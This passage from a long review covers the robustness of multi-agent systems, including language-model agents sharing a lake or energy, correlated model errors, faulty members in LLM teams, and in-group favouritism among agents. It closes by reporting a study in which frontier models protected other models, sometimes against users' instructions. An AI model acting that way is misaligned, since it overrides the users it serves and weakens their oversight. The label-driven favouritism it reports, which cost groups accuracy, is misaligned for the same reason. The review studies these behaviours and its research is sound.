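Gupta and colleagues then gave the same roles to seven language models through short instructions, such as preserving the lake or taking the largest possible share. They ran each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds. Only the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) followed the pattern from the harsh setting, in which altruists lasted longer. Smaller models collapsed early regardless of their instructions. Across all models, the proportion of altruists had no significant effect in the harsh setting (*p* = 0.106), but its effect differed significantly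 between models.

Mixed groups of language models were not consistently best in the rich setting. Smaller models often lasted longer when all the agents were selfish. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually ended at around 30 rounds, whatever their starting instructions. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists accounted for only 2%. The advantage of mixed groups therefore applies mainly to the simpler agents, which could copy each other's strategies directly.

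In these experiments, survival ended when the first agent starved, even if the other nine could have continued. Altruism here means restraint towards everyone, because an altruist could not give fish to a hungry neighbour and could only fish less in the hope that the neighbour would catch more.

The harsh setting applied from the first round, so it did not test how an established group responds to a sudden shortage. In one experiment with the rule-based agents, the researchers did make a sudden change by switching off punishment at step 15. Cooperation then declined quickly and the fish ran out sooner. This shows that a group can depend on enforcement even when its environment stays the same.

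In another comparison, using three of the language models, the researchers removed sources of social influence among the agents. Populations that neither saw how successful their peers were nor voted on a common rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for those with only the peer information and 27.1 for those with only the vote. Agents with neither still drew on the same lake and could harm each other. Because the comparison included no agents on separate lakes, it shows the value of agreeing on a rule among agents that share a resource, but not the value of being in a group.

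### Donations between agents that pay for computation

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which five small language models could give each other resources directly. The models earned energy by answering test questions, which the simulation treated as jobs worth 200, 500 or 800 units. They used energy for every token, or piece of text, that they generated, including their reasoning. The amount was 0.015 times the number of tokens times the square root of the model's size, so a thousand tokens took 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. A model shut down when its energy ran out, and only a donation could restart it.

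Each agent aimed to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the energy of all five agents in the cooperative condition. The researchers ran each condition five times with 12 jobs per round and five times with 6, and each run lasted 30 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds in which each agent was active.

| Agent (model size) | Competitive, 12 jobs | Cooperative, 12 jobs | Competitive, 6 jobs | Cooperative, 6 jobs |
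|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| 2 (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| 5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Total out of 150 | 109.2 | 112.2 | 106.4 | 107.6 |

With 12 jobs, competitive agents never donated, while agent 1 spent 29% of its turns on donations in the cooperative condition. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which stayed active longer, but some of the donors shut down, so the total number of active rounds hardly changed. Halving the number of jobs reduced this total by 2.8 rounds among competitive agents and 4.6 among cooperative ones. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they provide no evidence that the cooperative group was more robust.

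The donations were inefficient because they moved energy to the agents that used it least efficiently. In the cooperative condition with 12 jobs, the two largest models earned 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, while the smaller ones earned between 0.71 and 0.91. Restarting a large model kept it active for a few more rounds but used energy that could have kept a small model running for longer. The agents chose recipients largely because those models had shut down, and these were the models least like the donors in size. Hansen and colleagues didn't test a group that donated only to similar models.

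Conversation also used energy. When the researchers removed the phase in which agents recommended jobs to one another, the total active time with 12 jobs rose to 132.8 rounds in the competitive condition and 142.8 in the cooperative one. Agents chose the same job more often and had to split its reward, but the energy they saved outweighed this loss. Advice could therefore shorten an agent's life here, although it had almost no downside in the taxi experiments.

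Of the groups in these studies, the competitive agents are the closest to isolated agents because, with 12 jobs, they neither gave nor received energy. They still competed for the same jobs and exchanged recommendations, so a stricter comparison would give each agent its own jobs and no contact with the others. The scarcity runs began with 6 jobs, so they did not test the response to a sudden loss of jobs. A run that tested this could start with 12 jobs and halve the number in round 15, when the donors would already have used some of their reserves.

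## Groups of identical agents facing the same fault

Similar agents tend to fail together, which can leave no agent in the group able to help. If five agents each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the failures instead come from a shared weakness that the same event triggers in all five, they fail together one time in 10.

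The average loss is half an agent whether failures are independent or fully shared, but agents can help each other only when failures are independent. In that case, there is a 41% chance that at least one agent fails while at least one other still works. With a fully shared fault, this never happens, because all the agents work 90% of the time and all of them fail the other 10%.

Even an infrequent shared fault can make agents much more likely to fail together. Suppose each of five agents fails 10% of the time, and a shared fault causes a tenth of those failures while the rest are independent. All five then fail together about 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

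How much a shared weakness matters to agents that help only their own kind depends on the fault. Two identical robots rarely wear out a motor on the same day, but two copies of a program will both crash on the same input. Agents with the same weakness can still help one another if the fault reaches them at different times, or if they stored supplies beforehand, like the treasury in Rehm's lake experiments.

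### Two linked agents and a narrowed gap

Identical agents can also struggle with a fault that affects only one of them, if coping with it requires them to act differently. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with a task called Dynamic Passage. A joint connects two agents of different sizes, which have to pass through two gaps to reach a goal. In one kind of team, both agents used the same policy. In the other, each agent learned its own. The researchers changed the gaps during training:

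| Training iterations | Gaps | Same policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Learns the task | Learns the task |
| 100–700 | One too narrow for the larger agent | Falls to about 50% success, finds no solution | Falls to about 50% success, then recovers |
| 700–900 | Both wide | Regains its original performance | Regains its original performance |
| From 900 | One narrow again | Falls as before | No loss |

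When a gap first narrowed, the agents with separate policies lost as much as the identical agents. They had learned to behave almost alike because the task didn't yet require anything else. Over the next 600 iterations, or 36 million frames of simulation, they learned to send the larger agent through the wider gap. They kept this skill while both gaps were wide, so the second narrowing did them no harm. In the terms used here, they were more resilient to the first disturbance and more robust to the second. The results are averages over six runs.

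A 50% success rate would be expected if chance decided which agent took which gap. The identical agents needed a way to take on different jobs, and a single policy might have been enough if its inputs had shown which agent it was controlling.

Later work supports this reading. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows that variety improves a team's best possible reward only under some reward structures. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, agents that divide their effort identically can earn at most 0.5, while two specialists earn 1. If a task's score is the average effort, specialists also earn 0.5, so variety does not help.

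In simulations of moving agents, Amir and colleagues found that separate policies lost their advantage as agents observed more, because agents with the same policy could then act differently. A shared policy may not always do as well, however. In a foraging task in the earlier paper, agents with a shared policy could take different roles when told which member of the team they were, but they learned more slowly and scored lower than teams trained to stay varied.

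Bettini and colleagues also changed the starting positions of trained soccer teams whose players had different sizes and speeds. Players with different policies kept the roles that suited their bodies. Players that shared one policy all played the same way after the change, because they had been inferring their roles from where they started.

In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), training a language-model agent to solve tasks in several ways helped it keep completing them when its environment was disrupted. A group of identical agents might gain some protection if each knew several ways to do its job.

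### Language models that make the same mistakes

Systems designed separately can still fail in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested whether having different people write the same program independently would make software reliable. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using 23 language models, and again found many shared failures.

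Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

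Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites studies in which models from different companies gave identical wrong answers more often than the chance rate calculated for each pair of models.

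Shared errors make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A standard formula, given in *Hidden Clones* (2026), estimates how many independent votes a group is worth. If *n* agents' errors have a correlation of ρ between each pair, the group counts as

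*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents that ran on the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten counted as 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models on estimation questions, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65.

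Choosing models from several companies may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models was only 0.07. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company.

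Pairwise correlations can also understate how often an entire group fails. In the earlier example where a tenth of failures are shared, the correlation between any two agents is only 0.09, and by the formula, the five are equivalent to 3.7 independent agents. But all five fail together a thousand times as often as five independent agents would.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote or rule for choosing among the models' answers could have helped on those 17 problems, because none of the answers was right.

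These errors occur on ordinary questions rather than after a perturbation, but they limit help in the same way, because a model can't reliably correct a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company. This resembles in-group bias, but it can arise without any preference for similar models, because the judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

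### Larger groups of the same model

Interaction can amplify a shared tendency. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups of agents that all used the same language model. At each step, two random agents each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own last five encounters and were not told to reach agreement as a group. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from these probabilities.

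Groups of 24 agents almost always agreed on a word, but not always the one the agents had preferred at the start. Interaction strengthened some preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where the agents had been neutral. GPT-4o was initially neutral between the words in one pair, but 63% of runs with the smallest groups plotted ended on the same word. This share rose to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew.

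Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. In one case, agents running on Llama 3.1 reversed their initial preference only in groups of six or more, so tests on smaller groups would have missed the reversal.

A large group of copies therefore doesn't average out the quirks of its model. Chance events are less likely to change what such a group settles on, but this kind of stability may keep it in a bad state. The agents lost no points by agreeing on a biased word, and nobody disturbed them afterwards, so the experiment did not measure robustness. It also had no mixed groups, which might have shown whether variety prevents the effect.

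*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests with three newer models in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the underlying bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. The larger groups were probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

### Broken robots that hold back a swarm

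A fault in one agent can spread to others through the same interactions that let agents help one another. Robot swarms are often thought to be robust because no single robot is essential. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this assumption with ten small robots that moved as a group towards an infra-red beacon.

Each robot could detect whether it had a clear view of the beacon, but not the beacon's direction. Robots with a clear view kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moved the swarm towards the beacon. To keep the swarm together, a robot that hadn't needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turned towards the swarm's centre, which it estimated from its neighbours' infra-red flashes. The method needed at least five robots, a threshold similar to the minimum density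 that yeast producers need.

The researchers then disabled robots and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind, in ten runs for each fault:

| Fault | Mean time to leave the broken robots behind (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, assuming no slowdown | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 (the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

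A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle, and the delay it caused was small compared with the variation between runs. A robot whose motors fail keeps sending the flashes that normally hold the swarm together, so its neighbours continue to turn towards it and the swarm has to pull free. When two robots failed in this way, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with them, even in runs where the rest reached the beacon.

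Adding robots does not solve the problem, because larger swarms are wider and move more slowly, so they take longer to escape a partly failed member. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that escape takes about 88 seconds per robot, or almost an hour for a swarm of 40. If robots work for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 should fail during that hour. The researchers conservatively assumed that a swarm can tolerate the failure of at most 10% of its members, which is four robots in this case. In their model, the swarm has only a 50% chance of continuing to work. This result is an extrapolation from ten robots.

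Repairing robots before gradual faults hinder the swarm may help. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), this approach did as well as or better than reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested.

### Faulty members in teams of language models

Messages between language models can spread faults much as the robots' flashes did. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team produce errors and measured how much worse the team did. They tested six existing team designs on programming, maths, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They introduced the errors by rewriting an agent's instructions or by altering the messages it sent.

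| Team structure | How agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents all talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. The order of the three structures is therefore more reliable than the exact figures, and it was the same for both models and both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical teams to a top agent that sees several versions of the same work. In a linear team, the next agent may receive only the faulty version. But the study tested only two designs of each structure, and the designs also differed in size and roles, so structure may not explain the whole difference.

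The study also found that, without faults, teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent on a 100-point scale. One faulty member could lower a team's score to the single agent's level or below.

Agents can also use the links between them to send corrections. One linear programming team fell from 76.2 to 43.3 points when its coder became faulty. After the researchers told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector to check every message, the team scored 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. The taxis that broadcast surprising experiences had no such check, so a false report of a blocked street would have reached every taxi as easily as a true one.

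All the agents in a team ran on the same model, but the repair still worked because the researchers had given the fault to only one of them. A weakness of the model itself is harder to catch. For example, in all six team designs, a comment stating that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept code that was still wrong.

In some teams, injected errors improved the results. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents running the same model sometimes repeat themselves in a debate without making progress, and that an obvious error can interrupt this repetition. An error can also prompt the agents to recheck their work and fix mistakes that were already there.

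### The difficulty of coordinating a varied group

Varied groups avoid some shared faults but can find it harder to coordinate. In the coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models did much better than humans when they had to choose the same action as another player, and much worse when they had to choose a different one. Similarity therefore helps agents that need to match, such as two drivers choosing a side of the road, but not agents that need to spread out.

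Variety can also make training harder. In the five-a-side soccer game where players could kick the ball, teams whose players had separate policies, with no limit on how much these differed, failed to learn the task. Bettini and colleagues explain that these players couldn't share common skills such as dribbling. The best teams shared part of their policy and kept a set amount of variety. In one two-a-side version, a variety level of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5, though each result comes from only three training runs. Li and colleagues' tests of shared networks also gave mixed results.

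A varied group may also have to include weaker members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combining leading models with open-weight ones provided more independent evidence but didn't always give the most accurate majority vote. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, unless something in the question indicated which model to trust. But when two groups had members of similar quality, the group with less correlated errors did better.

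## Language-model agents that favour their own group

Model judges tend to overrate models from their own company, but this may be only because the models share mistakes. Experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether language-model agents treat similar agents better, and one set measured how such favouritism affects a group's work.

Three findings in this research are easy to confuse. An agent may prefer text that resembles its own, trust another agent because they share a label, or give up something to help that agent. Only the third is protection in the sense of the claim, because an agent gives up nothing by believing or voting for a member of its own group.

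### Groups that split by stated model family

Developers often build groups of agents from several companies' models, and prompts or message headers can reveal the name of each agent's model to the others. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how this information affects a group. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of models that anyone can download, including Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen.

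The agents played two games. In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time. In both games, each agent also sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds or fails as a whole, so an agent gains nothing if a member of its own family wins the election or avoids removal.

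To see whether the groups split, the researchers recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. An algorithm then sorted the agents into clusters whose members tended to agree. The researchers scored how well these clusters matched the model families, where 0 meant no better than chance and 1 meant a perfect match.

A split by family appeared in all 24 experiments with family names, each of which consisted of 50 runs, but in none of the 12 experiments without labels.

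### The false-label condition

Agents from one family share a model as well as a name, so they tend to write alike and make similar choices. When the names are true, grouping agents by name also groups them by similarity, so nobody can tell whether the agents are responding to the name or to the similarity.

The researchers therefore shuffled the names so that every agent had a wrong one. A Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma model, and the other agents would see it listed as Gemma too. The researchers then compared the clusters from these runs with the stated families and with the real ones. They also repeated the experiments with colours in place of family names, in case the names carried reputations. The table shows the scores for groups of nine agents, three from each of three families.

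| Labels that the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False family names | Stated families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False family names | Real families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per real family | Colours | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |
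| Shuffled colours | Real families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The clusters mainly followed the labels, even when these were arbitrary colours. In one run with false names, a Qwen model told it was a GPT model dropped a candidate labelled Qwen. It explained that a fellow GPT agent should not weaken GPT's influence.

When agents had false names, the clusters passed the researchers' test for a split by real family in only 2 of 12 experiments. Both of these experiments used nine agents from families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, any assignment of wrong names gives all the members of one real family the same wrong name. The stated and real families therefore overlap, which explains the two exceptions.

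The experiment separates stated from real identity well, but the agents often misidentified their own model family. When the researchers asked them which family they belonged to without giving them a label, only 35% of the answers were correct. When given a false label, the agents repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. A model that could reliably recognise its own family might behave differently.

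### Familiar text and shared labels

The same runs show that a model can respond to familiar text without that familiarity determining whom it follows. Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the messages it received. Models assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from their real family, whatever labels the agents had seen, but the probability they assigned to copying another agent's vote depended on the stated label.

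Similar text therefore cannot explain the split. It may still matter when a model judges written answers, where earlier studies have found that models favour their own text. Some studies link this preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Others attribute it to familiarity, since a model can easily predict its own text, but neither explanation requires the model to value the author.

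### What labels cost the group

The labels made joint work slower and less successful. The researchers also tested the agents on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The agents elected a leader, whose answer counted as the group's. The table shows results for groups of 12. The token counts include the agents' reasoning.

| Task and measure | No labels | True names | False names |
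|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, success | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election, tokens | 114,000 | 208,000 | 166,000 |
| Exclusion, success | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Exclusion, tokens | 219,000 | 295,000 | 274,000 |
| Science questions, success | 72.2% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| Science questions, tokens | 395,000 | 430,000 | 404,000 |

Across the two games, true names lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%. These averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group. In that setting, 8 of 100 runs succeeded without labels and none succeeded with them.

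False names also reduced success, so the loss does not depend on real model families working badly together. In one transcript from the science questions, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round it adopted a wrong answer from its Qwen contacts, and the group later elected the agent it had voted for.

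These results probably overstate how much labels matter in ordinary work. In the two games, agents had little else to base their choice of candidate on, so they may have used the label to coordinate. If they had differed in skill or track record, they would have had better reasons to prefer some agents over others. The experiments also did not include groups in which all agents had the same label, or in which each had a different one. Groups with a single shared label might even agree faster than groups without labels.

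The comparison is still useful for the claim about similar agents, because agents that favoured their own label did worse as a group than agents that could not tell one another apart. Similarly, in the ethnocentrism model, selective helpers supported a smaller population than indiscriminate helpers. But the language-model agents could not help others at a loss to themselves, nobody disturbed the groups partway through, and there were no isolated agents. The results therefore concern cooperation in normal conditions. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while keeping them available to the software that assigns and checks their work.

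### Believing a group that is wrong

A shared label can also lead an agent to give up a correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often repeated an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else give it. Twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families first answered questions alone. The researchers then asked each model the questions it had got right again, this time showing it the same wrong answer from seven other participants.

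These participants were scripted and each gave only a letter, so writing style could not affect the results. The researchers varied the label beside each answer and one sentence about group membership. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer, averaged over nine tasks.

| Group labels | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
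| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Without any labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time. On average, then, the labels made them discount outsiders more than they made them trust insiders. The arbitrary colours caused the largest discount. The exception was human majorities, which the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. The models may have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human.

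The increase for a model's own family was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models showed one. It becomes significant if Llama-3.2-3B is left out, which switched 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. This is weaker evidence than an effect across all twelve models, because the model is excluded for its unusual results.

In another set of trials, one of the seven participants gave the right answer. In Asch's experiment, a single dissenter like this made people far less likely to follow the majority. When the majority came from a model's own group, a correct outsider made the model more likely to follow it, raising the rate of switching to the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct member of the model's own group barely changed that rate.

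Most of these effects faded when the researchers told the models to reason before answering. The models then switched 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% with a majority from their own group and 5.6% with a majority from the other group, and neither difference from the unlabelled rate was significant. The bias is therefore mainly a risk for agents that answer without reasoning first. Designers may prefer such agents because reasoning uses more tokens.

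Agents that copy one another endanger a group because they add votes without adding evidence. Soffer and colleagues suggest having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. This would prevent errors from spreading through trust, but similar models could still make the same errors independently.

### Similar characters with conflicting answers

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with another kind of similarity. They gave each agent a one-sentence persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logic, and compared peers with similar and dissimilar personas. Similarity depended only on these personas, not on the underlying models. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, which newer models have since overtaken.

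In the main test, an agent that had answered a question correctly on its own then saw two different wrong answers, one from a similar peer and one from a dissimilar peer. The test measured the gap between how often the agent adopted each answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's gap grew from 4 percentage points when the two peers differed least in their similarity to it to 21 points when they differed most. The gap grew from 1 to 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 points for Qwen3-8B.

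The researchers used several controls to check that the personas caused this. In one, a single peer gave the same wrong answer with either a similar or a dissimilar persona. GPT-4o adopted the answer 38% of the time from the similar peer and 31% from the dissimilar one, so the persona had an effect, but most of the peer's influence remained without similarity. Hiding the peers' personas brought the preference for similar peers close to zero.

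Similarity also affected how much agents benefited from good advice. With the most dissimilar pairs of peers, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when both peers were wrong. A correct answer from the dissimilar peer raised this to 58%, and one from the similar peer to 87%.

These results are hard to apply to agents that favour their own kind because the models were playing personas. A model playing an engineer may be imitating how an engineer would decide whom to believe, and an engineer might have good reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question. Lei and colleagues also found that a simple instruction to judge answers without regard to who gave them reduced the bias more than two longer reasoning procedures did.

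### Giving up points for the group

Agents in these experiments could favour their group without giving anything up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) tested agents that had to give something up to do so, and found that group labels then mattered much less. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

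In the basic set-up, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. In the free version, it had to give all ten points away, while in the costly version it could keep as many as it liked. Favouritism is the number of points the agent gave its own group's candidate minus the number it gave the other candidate.

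Among the twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, a label alone, with no history, produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism in the free version and about 2 in the costly version. The shared history of the ten rounds mattered more in the costly version, where it added about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Most models extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label.

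To find out what agents learned from their history, Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The table shows the favouritism of five models in the costly version.

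| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most of the models copied what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring outsiders. The more capable models also put a candidate's own record ahead of its group membership. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the history came from real rounds, but it favoured its own group after reading a history in which groups favoured themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but showed little favouritism towards its own group.

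Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing protection, because an agent had to give up points to help another. But the points could not be used for anything, and the recipient was in no danger. Each point given was worth one point to the recipient, so the game did not test help that is worth more to the recipient than what the giver loses.

Another version suggests that a shared history can make agents give less weight to need. When agents had no history, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the poorer of two strangers, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. When agents had a history, the recipient's wealth made almost no difference in 12 models. If the same happened in a crisis, help might go to well-supplied members of a favoured group while others ran short.

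#### A betrayal and its repair

Chen also scripted a continuation in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with them. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, so they had stopped helping their own group but had not started helping the other.

Three quiet rounds did not restore the agents' stated attachment to the group. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group helped most. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 if the offenders had returned the points, 6.1 if they had apologised and 2.3 if nobody had done anything.

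The experiment is rare in this research because it measures recovery from a perturbation, in this case the betrayal. However, the recovery was in one agent's willingness to favour its group. The other members' actions were scripted, so the experiment could not show a group's output falling and recovering.

### Human text and experimental prompts

Agents may favour their group because they learned to from human writing, or because an experiment prompts them to. Soffer and colleagues consider training text the most likely source. A language model has no group to depend on, yet a meaningless colour shifts its answers in the same direction as it shifts people's. They also cite work by Tiancheng Hu and others, who found solidarity with insiders and hostility to outsiders in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. This evidence is stronger because assistant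 training cannot have caused a bias that base models already have.

The effects change easily when the prompt changes, which is evidence that they come from prompting. In the free version of Chen's game, the prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. Deleting that sentence cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter in the model tested. In the costly version, rewording the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini from 3.8 points to about zero, although nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. The splits by model family and the preference for similar personas also depended on information the researchers put in the prompt.

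Chen argues that a model reciting what it had read about group psychology would not favour the other group after watching its own group do so. That behaviour is good evidence against a fixed preference for one's own side, but it does not show where the tendency to copy a group came from, since human writing is also full of people copying their group. Most plausibly, models learn from text how groups behave, and a prompt then determines which group they follow and how strongly. Running the same tests on a base model and later versions of it would help to show how much each stage of training contributes.

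### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that frontier models acted to protect other models, sometimes against users' instructions. This finding does not show that such protection makes a group more robust. A protective model may neglect the group's task or keep a faulty member in place, and either could leave the group worse off.
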